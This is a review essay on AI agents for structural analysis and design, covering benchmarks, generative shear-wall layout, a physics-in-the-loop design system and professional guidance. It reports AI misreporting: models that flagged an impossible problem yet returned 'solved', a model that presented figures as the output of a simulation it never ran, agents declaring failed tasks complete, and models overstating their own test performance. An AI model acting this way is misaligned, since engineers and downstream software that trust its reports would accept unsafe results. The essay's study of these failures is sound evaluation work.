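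In June, *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reported tests on ten three-dimensional buildings, including some with setbacks, voids and L-shaped or U-shaped plans. Each building was described as a grid seen from above, with a number of storeys for each cell and zero for an open atrium. A run counted as correct only if every monitored result was within 1% of that from a model the researchers had built by hand. The agents were correct in 90% of runs on average, and in at least 80% for each building. A run took about three minutes and cost less than 20 cents.

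GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, again working alone, got none of the ten buildings right. Only 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's could be imported. Both models had to write a file that can exceed a thousand lines in a single attempt, without testing it in SAP2000. When Geng and colleagues merged their own two translation agents into one, the success rate also fell to zero on the three buildings they tried. These results are therefore better evidence of how models perform when they write such a file in one attempt than of how they would perform if they could run the software, read the error messages and correct the file.

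The agents' remaining errors were in sections and loads. Some runs gave columns a beam's section or left a section out, while others omitted loads or added loads that weren't in the description. Both kinds of error arise after the last automatic geometry check. A check on sections and loads would be easy to write for these test buildings, where every column has the same section and every slab the same load, but harder for a real building with dozens of section types.

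Geng and colleagues suggest comparing results from different programs, which many engineers do. This would expose a mistake made in translating the structured description into one program's input file. But all three input files come from the same description, so a load missing from it would be missing from all three, and the programs would give the same wrong answer.

The success rates also come from a narrow range of tests. The SAP2000 test had no errors in 200 runs, but these were ten repeats of 20 frames, all with the same supports and load pattern. Counting each frame once puts the error rate below about 15%, compared with about 1.5% if all 200 runs were independent. On a larger frame with ten bays and up to ten storeys, the March system was right in 80% of runs. When Geng and colleagues kept the instructions but used a single language model throughout, average accuracy on the original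 20 frames fell from 99% to 90% with GPT-OSS, 79% with Llama and 69% with Qwen. A firm that changes the language model inside such a tool should therefore retest it.

Three architecture students each described a frame in a different way. One followed the standard template, another used gridlines, and the third called the frame a three-by-three square. The agents got all three right in all ten runs, so the exact wording may matter less than the type of structure.

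### A sound solver and an unsuitable method

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, used a similar division of labour to calculate the reliability index β, rather than the forces and displacements that a structural analysis gives. Their language model agents turn a written problem into a list of uncertain quantities and a formula for failure, choose a calculation method and write the code. A conventional solver then computes β and the probability of failure.

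All 20 test problems ran, with a median error of 3.8% in the failure probability. When Gemma 4, the language model behind most of the agents, answered the same questions directly, the median error was 76.6%. In one direct answer, the model presented its figures as the output of a simulation, although it could not run one.

But for a bridge girder, the agents reported β = 3.03, a failure probability of about 1 in 800, when the reference value was 2.00, or about 1 in 40. Every step had run correctly, but the planning agent had chosen the first-order reliability method, which replaces the boundary between safe and failing combinations of inputs with a straight line. In this problem the boundary was strongly curved. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values and counts the failures, gave the reference answer with only 30,000 samples.

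In a separate test, the planning agent chose the same category of method as the reference answer for 13 of the 20 problems. Some of its other choices would only have added computing time. The system asks the user to confirm the method before running the analysis. This is a sensible safeguard for a specialist, but Jeon and colleagues also intend the tool for people without training in reliability theory, who may have little basis for disagreeing with the agent.

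### StructureClaw: producing a model and producing the right one

Geng and colleagues wrote their agents for one family of frames. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of a broader system on 150 scenarios, half in Chinese and half in English. Fifty are standard tasks with complete information, covering beams, trusses, columns, portal frames, and steel and concrete frames. Each of nine language models attempted every task three times. A run succeeded only if it passed every check. The checks included comparing its structural model with a reference model, part by part, and its results with stored reference results.

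Qin and colleagues ran the standard tasks in two ways. In one, the agent had only generic instructions for structural work. In the other, it received more guidance on validation and could choose specialised "skills", each with instructions for a particular kind of structure and rules about which files the agent must produce.

| Result on the 50 standard tasks | Generic skills | Specialised skills and validation |
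|---|---|---|
| Structure matched the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Passed every check | 22.0% | 82.9% |
| Passed every check in all three repeats | 14.0% | 67.3% |

With generic skills, 87.0% of runs produced a structural model, but only about one model in four was complete and correct. Counting finished models would therefore have overstated the system's readiness.

The two conditions differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from validation and how much from better instructions. It does suggest that the program coordinating the agent matters little. With the language model GLM-5.2 and the same tools and skills, the general-purpose agent program OpenClaw reached 96.7%, compared with 97.3% for StructureClaw. StructureClaw scored lower with other models, reaching 91.3% with GPT-5.5, 86.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 50.0% with MiniMax-M3.

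StructureClaw's own validation checks that the file is complete, its cross-references match, its numbers are finite, and its supports and loads are properly defined. A beam load entered as 1 kN per metre instead of 10 would presumably pass. The benchmark can catch that mistake because it compares against a reference model, which an engineer on a new project doesn't have.

Repeating a run helps catch only some errors. If every attempt had the same independent 82.9% chance of success, 57% of cases would pass three times in a row. In fact 67.3% did, so the failures must cluster in certain cases. The same pattern appears in a second set of 50 scenarios, in which information is missing, conflicting or invalid. In 19.1% of the combinations of scenario and language model, some attempts passed and some failed, so an engineer who ran the agent three times would have a good chance of noticing a disagreement.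 In another 8.5%, all three attempts failed, and if they failed in the same way, the engineer would see three matching answers.

On that second set, 82.6% of runs passed every check. When the scenario called for a question to the user, the agents asked it in about 96% of runs. They failed more often afterwards, when they had to apply the corrected information throughout the rest of the work.

The last 50 scenarios start from an image or a CAD drawing instead of text. Only 53.2% of runs succeeded, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did best at 76.7%. The agents recognised the type of structure in about 80% of runs but built a matching model in only 53.5%. Engineers receive much of their information as drawings, but according to *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026), the earlier structural agents it reviewed work from text, scripts or digital building models, not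 from images of drawings.

### Problems with no solution

Sometimes the problem description is wrong, and the model should refuse to answer. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a test of 14 language models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, run in September and October 2026. Each pair consists of a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing a single value or assumption, such as raising the load above the beam's collapse load. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every reference answer. The models had no solver or other tools, and the instructions didn't warn them that a problem might be faulty. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

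In one pair of problems, a beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm. A gauge at that end shows the same movement in the valid version, but 2.84 mm downwards in the impossible version. GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the impossible version because of the contradiction. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on the reading.

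Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model pointed out the flaw but then solved a repaired version and gave the status "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but software that read only the status would pass the numbers on to the next step. In five of the 11 cases, the model did not mention the correction even in the structured answer's explanation field.

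Eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the beam on the bed, where it is natural to ignore a suspicious gauge, so the rate might differ for other kinds of flaw. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems.

Solving valid problems and rejecting impossible ones were partly separate skills. The first column of results comes from another 25 valid problems of the same types.

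| Model | Valid problems solved, of 25 | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid problems than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many impossible ones. A firm that chose between them only by accuracy on valid problems would pick Opus 4.8, which is more likely to analyse a structure that can't exist. Across all 14 models, however, those that solved more valid problems also tended to reject more impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

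Geng and colleagues' agents used GPT-OSS 120B for reasoning. The model solved none of these problems by itself, but the agents got nearly every plane frame right when they combined it with a conventional solver. It rejected ten invalid problems, but this isn't a sign of caution, because it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid ones, always on the grounds that they were too hard to calculate by hand. An agent built on it can set up a routine frame, but nothing in this test suggests that it would detect a faulty description.

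Rejection rates also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs. About a day later, with the same instructions, it rejected only 12. Yang and Wang couldn't determine whether the provider had changed the model or whether the model's results normally vary that much.

When Yang and Wang changed the reply for rejecting a problem from "cannot solve" to "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30 and Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. But Opus 4.8 then solved 19 of the valid problems in the pairs instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29. A developer could avoid some of that loss by using one request to look for defects and another to write the input file, though Yang and Wang didn't test this. They also didn't test agents that can call a solver. A solver would expose some impossible problems, such as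 a load beyond collapse, if the agent chose an analysis that allows the steel to yield, because a linear elastic analysis would return an answer as usual.

### Newer models and project files

Most of the frame tests used models that were no longer the newest by late 2026. More recent benchmarks test newer models on messier material, but little of that material is structural analysis alone.

*PLE*, a Google benchmark by Han, Zhuang and colleagues (October 2026), comes closest to office work. It has 85 tasks, ten of them structural. An agent receives an average of 61 files per task, including drawings, spreadsheets, letters and superseded revisions, and must produce the documents a client would pay for. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 50.6% overall and 46.6% on the structural tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3% overall.

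A score of 46.6% doesn't mean that 46.6% of the designs were right. For most of the structural and similar tasks, the formula is

score = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × G × O

where p is the share of requirements met, G is 1 if the design meets every requirement for safety and feasibility and 0 otherwise, and O measures how economical the design is. A safe but unimaginative design gets 40%. On the tasks that engineers and AI agents had written together, which include all ten structural ones, Opus 5.5 met 91% of the requirements on average, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every safety and feasibility requirement. A roof with one overloaded joist would also meet most of its requirements.

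These scores are hard to compare with those from the frame tests because many of the tasks require the agent to choose the design as well as analyse it. Han and colleagues also made tasks harder whenever an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, did too well on them, so low scores are partly a result of how the tasks were made.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 professional programs for mechanical, electronic and building design. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. The agent declared the task complete in 74% of Opus 5's failed runs and 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one failed run, an agent entered a load as a pressure when the task called for a force. If an engineer wants 10 kN on a plate of 0.25 square metres and the agent enters 10 kN per square metre, the plate carries a quarter of the intended load. The software would not normally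 flag this, because the input is valid.

The language models did worst at passing work between programs, succeeding in only 6 of the 168 runs that required it. In one failure, the drawing lost its scale when a second program imported it. Structural engineering offices routinely move structural models between drawing, analysis and design programs, so this result matters more to them than the overall score. Gao and colleagues also set four of the tasks without prescribing the programs or the order of work, and success rose from none of 28 runs to 13 of 28.

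*OWE-Bench* (Hu and Wei, 2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, from November 2026. The model scored 54.6% on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft. The models in the study overestimated their own performance on hidden tests by 21 percentage points on average, so an agent's report that its analysis is correct is weak evidence. Structural engineers would most like to know how often Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra analyses an ordinary building frame correctly when it can run the software itself, but nobody appears to have published this figure.

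### What the test frames leave out

The text in Geng and colleagues' tests specifies several things that engineers normally have to decide themselves, including how the members connect. In the text, every column is fixed at its base, but a real column stands on a steel plate with a few bolts, and the stiffness of that connection lies somewhere between fixed and pinned. In the small portal frame above, changing the bases from fixed to pinned raises the moment at the top of the right-hand column from 58 to 125 kN·m and the sideways movement from 11 to 59 mm. The agent can write either version without error, but deciding which is closer to the real structure requires a drawing of the base plate and some knowledge of the foundation.

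Another is the load path, the route by which a load reaches the ground. The text for the plane frames states that each beam carries 10 kN per metre. On a real project, an engineer might instead have a floor load of 2.5 kN per square metre and beams 4 metres apart. If the slab spans from beam to beam, each inner beam carries 2.5 × 4 = 10 kN per metre. If it spans parallel to the beams, they carry very little and other members carry the load. The same applies to wind, which acts on the cladding and reaches the frame through floors, bracing and walls. The June system can't yet model bracing or shear walls, which many buildings rely on to resist wind and earthquakes. All of Geng and colleagues' tests also assume static loads and elastic members, so none covers cracking, yielding or buckling.

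Real documents also contradict each other. Suppose the architect's plan shows a bay of 6.0 metres and a later revision shows 6.6. The moment in a simply supported beam grows with the square of the span, so an agent that uses the older plan underestimates the moment by 17%. The resulting model would be complete and consistent, and would pass every automatic check described here. To find the mistake, an engineer has to compare the input with the documents. This is much quicker if the agent lists each value it used, the file it came from and any conflicting value it set aside.

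## AI systems that propose whole building designs

Some AI systems propose a building's structure, including where the walls go, how many there are and how thick the columns should be. An agent that builds an analysis model, by contrast, starts from a structure someone has already designed. Much of the early research on proposing structures dealt with concrete residential towers, whose plans are fairly uniform.

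### Learning where to put shear walls

Shear walls are the stiff concrete walls that resist wind and earthquakes. In a residential tower they usually stand where the architect has already drawn a wall, so the engineer chooses which of those walls should be structural. If there are too few shear walls, the tower sways too much, and if most of them are at one end, it twists.

Liao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Automated structural design of shear wall residential buildings using generative adversarial networks*, used two neural networks to make this choice. The first, the generator, takes the architect's plan as a coloured image and redraws it with some of the grey walls in red to mark them as shear walls. The second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's drawings from those of engineers. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer easily tell them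 apart.

This kind of training is unstable, and the generator may neglect some of the patterns in the data. He, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AIBIM*, show a plan from the 2021 network in which the walls have ragged edges and don't properly enclose the lift shafts. They used a diffusion model instead. During training, software adds random noise to an engineer's drawing in many small steps:

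x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_{t−1} + √β_t × ε

Here x_{t−1} is the drawing before the step, ε is the noise and β_t sets how much noise to add. By the last step the drawing is almost entirely noise. A network learns to recover the engineer's walls from the noisy drawing, given the architect's plan and a number representing the building's height and earthquake zone. To design a new building, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Another random start gives another layout, so an engineer can ask for several. *Constructing a personalized AI assistant for shear wall layout using Stable Diffusion* (2023) adapts a general-purpose image generator to the same task.

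He and colleagues had only 175 training drawings, which they flipped and rotated to make 700. The number for height and earthquake zone is a label rather than a calculation, and the network can learn from it that engineers draw more shear walls for some groups of buildings than for others. In the test drawings, engineers made 41% of the wall area structural in one group and 66% in the group with the strongest earthquakes.

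### Scoring a layout against an engineer's drawing

Researchers first judged these layouts by how closely they matched the engineer's own:

score = η × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × W)

S is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets of shear walls, the same measure that developers use for crack masks. W is a weighted average of the IoU for shear walls, other walls, windows and doors. The factor η lowers the score if the layout has too much or too little shear wall overall. The table compares three networks on buildings in two height groups in a moderate earthquake zone.

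| Buildings | Measure | 2021 network | Best later adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First height group | Shear-wall overlap, S | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| First height group | Score | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Second height group | Shear-wall overlap, S | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Second height group | Score | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

He and colleagues also measured how much the images look like engineers' drawings in general, and the diffusion model again did better than the 2021 network. Neither measure involves mechanics.

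Suppose an engineer's plan has 40 equal shear walls and 40 other walls of the same size. A network copies the plan exactly except for two missing shear walls, both at the same end of the building. The layout scores about 0.90, well above anything in the table, but the building is now lopsided and may twist in an earthquake. The score would be the same if the two missing walls had come from opposite ends. A low score can also be misleading, because two engineers could place the walls differently and both produce a sound building.

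Later studies added structural analysis to the evaluation. *Intelligent design of shear wall layout based on diffusion models* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also compared storey drift, using elastic analysis. *Intelligent design of dimensions of reinforced concrete frame structure components* (Gu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) moved from layout to sizing, using a diffusion model to set the dimensions of members in concrete frames. The resulting drifts were in line with those of engineers' designs, and the amount of material was within 1% of theirs. This is much better evidence than a pixel score, but it is still limited to buildings that have an engineer's design for comparison.

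### Use by design firms

Xinzheng Lu of Tsinghua University, who helped develop the 2021 network, reports in *Generative-AI Design and Intelligent Optimization of Building Structures* that more than a hundred design and research institutes have adopted his group's platform, which has affected thousands of projects. Nobody appears to have published an independent count. "Adopted" could mean anything from a trial account to daily use, and the figure doesn't measure how much of each layout the engineers kept.

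Other papers in this field are more cautious. *Intelligent design and optimization system for shear wall structures* (2024) says existing deep-learning methods for shear walls suffer from poor quality and usability, and adds a language model and an optimiser. *AIstructure-Copilot* (2024) aims to fit the tools into engineers' normal workflow, because cloud services did not integrate well with it. Wang and Liao's review *Generative AI-driven architectural and structural engineering designs* (September 2026) finds that research on designing the architecture and the structure together is still limited. Most of these tools therefore fit a structure into a plan that an architect has already finished.

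If an engineer analyses and corrects the layout before anyone relies on it, this is checked use, and a poor layout wastes the engineer's time. Newer systems are meant to automate the analysis and correction as well.

### Vibe Building

In "vibe coding", a programmer describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the language model writes, as long as it runs. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask what test would have to replace "it runs" if the product were a building. In their system, PE-Loop ("physics engine in the loop"), a language model proposes changes, but only a conventional mechanics program can accept them. This program always gives the same answer for the same design.

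For each check j, the program calculates a quantity q_j, such as storey drift, and compares it with the limit in the design code:

ρ_j = s_j × (limit_j − q_j) / |limit_j|

V = the smallest of all the ρ_j

The sign s_j is +1 for an upper limit and −1 for a lower one, so a positive margin ρ_j means that the design meets the limit. The design passes only if V is zero or more. In an invented example, the code limits drift to 0.125% of the storey height and the program calculates 0.100%, a margin of +0.20. The code also requires the earthquake force at the base to be at least 3.2% of the building's weight, and the program calculates 3.0%, a margin of −0.06. The positive drift margin can't offset this shortfall, so V is −0.06 and the design fails.

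One round of the loop goes as follows:

1. From the brief, the language model chooses a structural system, which fixes whether the building starts with a concrete core, shear walls or neither.
2. The mechanics program analyses the building with the thickest columns allowed, 2.50 metres square.
3. If that design passes, a search looks for the thinnest columns that also pass. There are 45 sizes in steps of 50 mm, and the search halves the range each time, so it needs at most six analyses. One more confirms the result.
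4. If even the thickest columns fail, the language model receives the list of failed checks and picks one change. It can add a core or a wall, reshape the core, adjust the beams, the concrete grade or the taper of the columns, or switch to another structural system. The next round then starts at step 2.

Suppose a tower without a core fails at 2.50 metres because it twists too much, and the language model adds a core. The new design passes at 2.50 metres. The search then tries 1.40 (pass), 0.85 (fail), 1.15 (pass), 1.00 (fail), 1.10 (pass) and 1.05 metres (fail), and selects 1.10. With the confirmation and a final measurement, this takes ten of the 15 permitted analyses. If the system runs out of analyses or uses all three permitted changes first, it reports that it found no acceptable design.

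Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,577 buildings under six families of design codes, including the Chinese, European and American ones. After screening, they sorted 3,216 of them by difficulty with an exhaustive search. Resizing members was enough for 1,836, another 345 needed an extra core or wall, and 1,035 had no solution within the changes allowed. The main results come from 130 of the buildings that needed an extra core or wall, each attempted three times.

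### A language model as the judge

In the central experiment, the only change was that a language model, instead of the mechanics program, decided whether to accept each design. The experiment used 60 of these buildings, again with three attempts each. The language model received the brief, the code limits and the dimensions of the design, but no analysis results. The mechanics program checked every design afterwards.

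| Judge | Designs accepted, of 180 | Accepted designs that met the limits | Accepted designs that broke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics program | 140 | 140 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also proposed the changes | 89 | 37 | 58.43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model | 72 | 31 | 56.94% |

More than half of the designs that the language models accepted broke the code limits, and the stronger model was hardly better. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, wrong verdicts also led the loop to use 44% of its evaluations on misdirected repairs and to deliver 37 sound designs instead of 140.

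The zero in the first row is guaranteed, because the same program made the decision and marked it. The language models also had a nearly impossible task, since nobody can reliably tell from a list of dimensions whether a tower drifts by 0.12% or 0.13%. An engineer would refuse to sign on that basis. A language model given the analysis results might do far better, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test one. The result does rule out relying on a second model to review the first one's design without a structural analysis.

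The choice of language model mattered less when the mechanics program determined when to stop. With four different models, PE-Loop's pass rate on the checks used during design ranged from 77 to 91%. The coding agent Codex could call the same mechanics program but decided for itself when to stop, and its pass rate ranged from 14 to 83%. With the model GLM 5.2 Fast, however, Claude Code reached 87%, compared with 77% for PE-Loop.

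On a separate set of 59 easier buildings, a search without a language model found acceptable designs as often as PE-Loop. The language model roughly halved the number of analyses. Its designs passed a later wind check more often (72% compared with 19 to 31%) but used 5.7% more concrete.

### From 91% to 36%

The checks used during design were easier to pass than the other checks. The table covers the 390 answers PE-Loop gave with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 130 main buildings. A design that failed the check in the first row counts as failing all the others.

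| Check | Designs that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checks used during design | 356 | 91.28% |
| Separate earthquake check | 237 | 60.77% |
| Separate wind check | 273 | 70.00% |
| Constructability check | 181 | 46.41% |
| All of them | 139 | 35.64% |

During design, the program uses simplified earthquake forces that don't vary with time. The separate earthquake check applies a recorded ground motion, scaled to suit the site, to the finished design. A third of the designs that had passed the earlier checks drifted too much in this one. Both separate checks are elastic, so they leave out cracking and yielding, and they load the building in only one horizontal direction. The earthquake check also uses a single record, whereas design codes normally require several. A design that passes this rough test could therefore still fail a full analysis.

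The constructability check caused the largest losses, although it applies only one rule from the Chinese codes, that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. PE-Loop thickens the columns before it tries adding another wall, and it deepens the beams as the columns get thicker. When the columns are 6 metres apart and 1.45 metres thick, the beams are 1.16 metres deep and have a clear span of 4.55 metres, which is only 3.9 times their depth.

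Jiang and colleagues have a correction for this, which limits the depth of the beams and the thickness of the columns before each analysis. The runs in the table did not use it. With the correction, only 61.54% of designs passed the checks used during design, because many had relied on thick columns that broke the rule. But 45.38% now passed every check, still fewer than half, and the average design used 10% less concrete.

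The list of checks used during design also has a large gap, because it covers only the behaviour of the building as a whole, such as drift, twisting, stability and the variation in stiffness from storey to storey. Jiang and colleagues say the loop enforces strength limits too, but they left out the code's limit on compression in columns because their software doesn't provide the forces in individual members. A design can therefore pass every row of the table without anyone having compared the load effect in each column with its resistance, which is a fundamental check in structural engineering.

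### Three layers of verification

A multi-agent study from August 2026 does check the stress in members, but on much simpler structures. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, cover beams, trusses and small plane frames, and verify each design in three layers:

- **The analysis software.** Ten standard problems have known answers, from textbook formulas or a separate commercial program. The software must match them within 1 to 3%, and developers have to repeat the test whenever they change it.
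- **The model.** A program checks that the structure has joints, at least one support and properly applied loads. The user then sees a drawing with the dimensions, supports and loads, and has to confirm it before the analysis starts. This is meant to catch misreadings, such as taking the total length of a beam for one span.
- **The result.** Another program compares deflection, stress and slenderness with the code limits. If a beam sags 21% too much, the language model receives that figure along with an instruction to deepen the section or use a stronger material, and tries again, up to ten times.

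Across 44 test cases, each run ten times, the repair loop raised compliance with the code from 56.8% to 98.6%. The starting figure depends heavily on the mix of cases, because all 20 simply supported and cantilever beams passed without repair and all 15 trusses and frames failed. The gains on trusses (0% to 100%) and frames (0% to 93%) are more informative than the overall gain.

About six of the 440 runs still ended with a design that violated the code. In each case the fault was in the frame's layout, which the loop can't change because it adjusts only sizes and materials. The system marked each of these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations. Such a tool should report failures this way, so that an engineer knows which designs need attention.

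The weak point is the second layer, the confirmation step. Luo and colleagues scripted the user's responses to make the tests repeatable, so no person looked at the drawings. Of the three layers, only this one could catch a load or span that is wrong but plausible, and the 98.6% score does not measure how often people would notice such an error. The third layer also guided the repairs as well as giving the final verdict, so an omission in its rules would not have lowered the score.

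### Rules and facts that nobody wrote down

A mechanics program can reject a design only for breaking a rule that someone has given it. On the 59 easier buildings, the loop didn't enforce the beam rule, and 72% of PE-Loop's otherwise acceptable designs broke it, as did 43 to 51% of those from the four other agents. A search for the cheapest design that passes tends to reduce any margin the rules don't protect, so a missing rule can affect a large share of designs.

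Wrong loads are harder to guard against because they enter before any rule applies. Suppose someone enters a wind load 30% too low, and the program reports a drift at 80% of the limit. The true drift is 0.80 / 0.70 = 114% of the limit, but the certificate shows a margin of +0.20. Jiang and colleagues' separate checks might not help, since they use the same model of the building and much of the same site data. An engineer who knows the tower will stand on an exposed ridge might question the wind load.

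Unusual load paths cause trouble because the software has to fit every building into a template. PE-Loop's template has square columns on a regular grid, plus cores and walls. If a hotel needs a ballroom on the ground floor, some columns have to stop above it and a deep beam has to carry their load sideways, but the template has no such beam. For most of the benchmark's buildings, even the plan is a guess, based on the floor area and an assumed length of 1.3 times the width.

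Outside their main tests, Jiang and colleagues modelled a 13-storey building based on the town hall in Hilversum, in which a slender tower is joined to lower wings. Their software left the frame in four unconnected pieces. The mechanics program analysed it anyway, and the pieces moved independently in the simulated earthquake. Anyone watching the animation could see that something was wrong, but a limit on drift doesn't test whether the building is in one piece.

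Ronan Point lacked robustness against local damage. Neither study tests for this by removing a column or wall from the design. Developers could add such a test, but someone would first have to decide which damage to consider and how much collapse to tolerate. Until then, optimisation may reduce robustness by trimming the spare strength that lets a damaged structure carry its load another way. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the repair loop cut material by about 6% and lowered the average minimum safety factor from 10.4 to 6.7, which is still ample.

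### Automatic checks and hurried reviewers

Human reviewers miss things as well. An engineer with an afternoon to review a tower will probably look at a few members and the main results, and trust the rest. People also differ widely from one another, as the bridge inspectors at Purdue did when they looked for the same cracks. A program applies every check to every design in the same way, however many it reviews.

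Automatic checking can also go beyond what the code requires. The Chinese seismic code requires an analysis with recorded ground motions only for buildings above 100 metres in moderate earthquake zones and above 60 metres in the most severe. Jiang and colleagues ran one on every design, including buildings under 24 metres. Even a careful engineer might never do this for a ten-storey block. The analysis showed that a third of the designs that had looked acceptable were not.

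A program may well check written rules more thoroughly than a human reviewer. It makes sense to leave those rules to software and have the engineer examine the loads, the load paths and the effects of damage. But a reviewer who is short of time may see a certificate with every margin positive and skip those questions too. Jiang and colleagues warn that their certificate covers compliance with the listed clauses, not the safety of the building, and that no licensed engineer has reviewed the designs. Neither study measured how many errors human reviewers would have caught in the same designs, and Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

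## What professional bodies, standards and law require

A licensed engineer would have to take responsibility for PE-Loop's tower designs before anyone could build them. Several professional bodies now advise engineers on what to do before relying on AI for such designs. Laws and standards address some of the same issues, but few address AI in structural engineering specifically.

### Two guidance pages from the Institution of Structural Engineers

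The most specific advice comes from the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a professional body based in the UK. Its *Implementing AI in structural engineering* is for firms that use AI to find design standards, build finite element models, size members, write reports or assess existing structures. It follows the principles of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

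The page opens with seven questions for a new project. They ask whether clients know about the AI and the data it collects, whether the team has documented and shared its risk assessments, and whether data security is adequate. The rest concern the process for dealing with AI problems, regular evaluation of the tools, staff training, and plans to update or retire each tool. The firm should then take these steps:

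1. Write an AI policy and give it to clients and others on the project. The policy should distinguish between tools for the firm's own use, tools whose output goes to others, and tools the firm develops for others to use.
2. Assess the risks, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals, such as every quarter or year. A senior engineer should review any design that an AI tool produces. Junior engineers should not get such tools until they have shown that they understand the process themselves.
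3. Check the law. Many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design, and IStructE asks firms whether they still meet this requirement when they use AI. They also need to know who owns the drawings and data they upload.
4. Make someone responsible for AI and set up a way to report concerns. The firm must be able to shut down an unsafe tool and track earlier projects that may contain the same error.
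5. List the software and data in use, control who has access, and make sure that engineers understand how the tools produce their outputs.
6. Plan for each tool's retirement. A tool that designs to the first-generation Eurocodes may have to go when the second generation takes effect.

Tracking earlier projects is especially useful for AI, because a fault in one model can affect every project that used it. To do this, a firm needs to record which version of the tool sized which members. The senior engineer's review is the main safeguard for the accuracy of the designs. IStructE sets no minimum accuracy for a tool and does not prescribe a test or depth of review.

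IStructE suggests not using AI tools that rely on a database of past projects for hospitals, power stations, rail bridges or main road bridges, because the database could attract hackers. The accompanying *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist* is less strict and allows AI on sensitive projects if it is properly secured. Both precautions are meant to prevent the theft of drawings, and a secure tool could still give wrong answers.

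IStructE's *Calculation models*, the second page, covers language models. It recommends models hosted entirely within the firm for sensitive data, and sets out six principles for producing calculations:

1. Expect the ability of an inexperienced junior engineer, but one who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help.
2. Give the model the context, such as the country, the type of structure and its materials.
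3. Break the task into small steps, such as the bending resistance of one beam.
4. Specify the output, including clause numbers, formulas and a definition of every quantity.
5. Tell the model which tasks remain human. It should explain the procedure, and a person should work through the calculation.
6. Check the logic and the references with the design standard at hand, because language models can invent equations.

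The fifth principle looks dated. IStructE supports it with GPT-4's June 2025 answer about its own reliability. In Yang and Wang's tests, the best language models solved all 25 ordinary mechanics problems without a solver, and agents usually leave the arithmetic to conventional software. A better reason for caution now is that an agent may analyse the wrong structure, even if its calculations are correct. Read strictly, the principle would rule out agents that use conventional software in this way, yet IStructE's first page lists help with finite element models among the uses it covers.

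The rules on checking are less outdated. Engineers may use a language model to look for omissions in their own work, but this doesn't count as a check. Once they issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility. IStructE also refers to the check categories for British trunk roads and motorways, which run from 0 for the simplest structures to 3 for the most complex. In categories 2 and 3, the designer must record which language model they used, and the checker should not use the same one or any tool based on it. Many firms' in-house tools are built on the same few commercial models, so two tools with different names may miss the same errors.

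This rule may still be too narrow. In Yang and Wang's test, two-thirds of the failures by Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 to reject impossible problems involved the same type of problem. These are separate models from one company, and a checker could argue that they don't share an underlying model.

### Differences between professional bodies

In July 2026, Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering organisations, issued advice for all branches of engineering. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues, divides uses of AI into three tiers. Tidying up text needs only a basic review. Preliminary analysis needs review by a competent engineer, who compares it with known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences a design decision, a safety-critical element or formal sign-off needs formal verification and validation,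 traceable sources and an independent review.

Cortis and colleagues also advise engineers to approve only work that they understand well enough and can justify from engineering principles, evidence and standards. This condition is hard to meet with a learned strength model because an engineer can't follow 800 decision trees from input to output. The justification would have to come from testing the model on specimens outside its training data.

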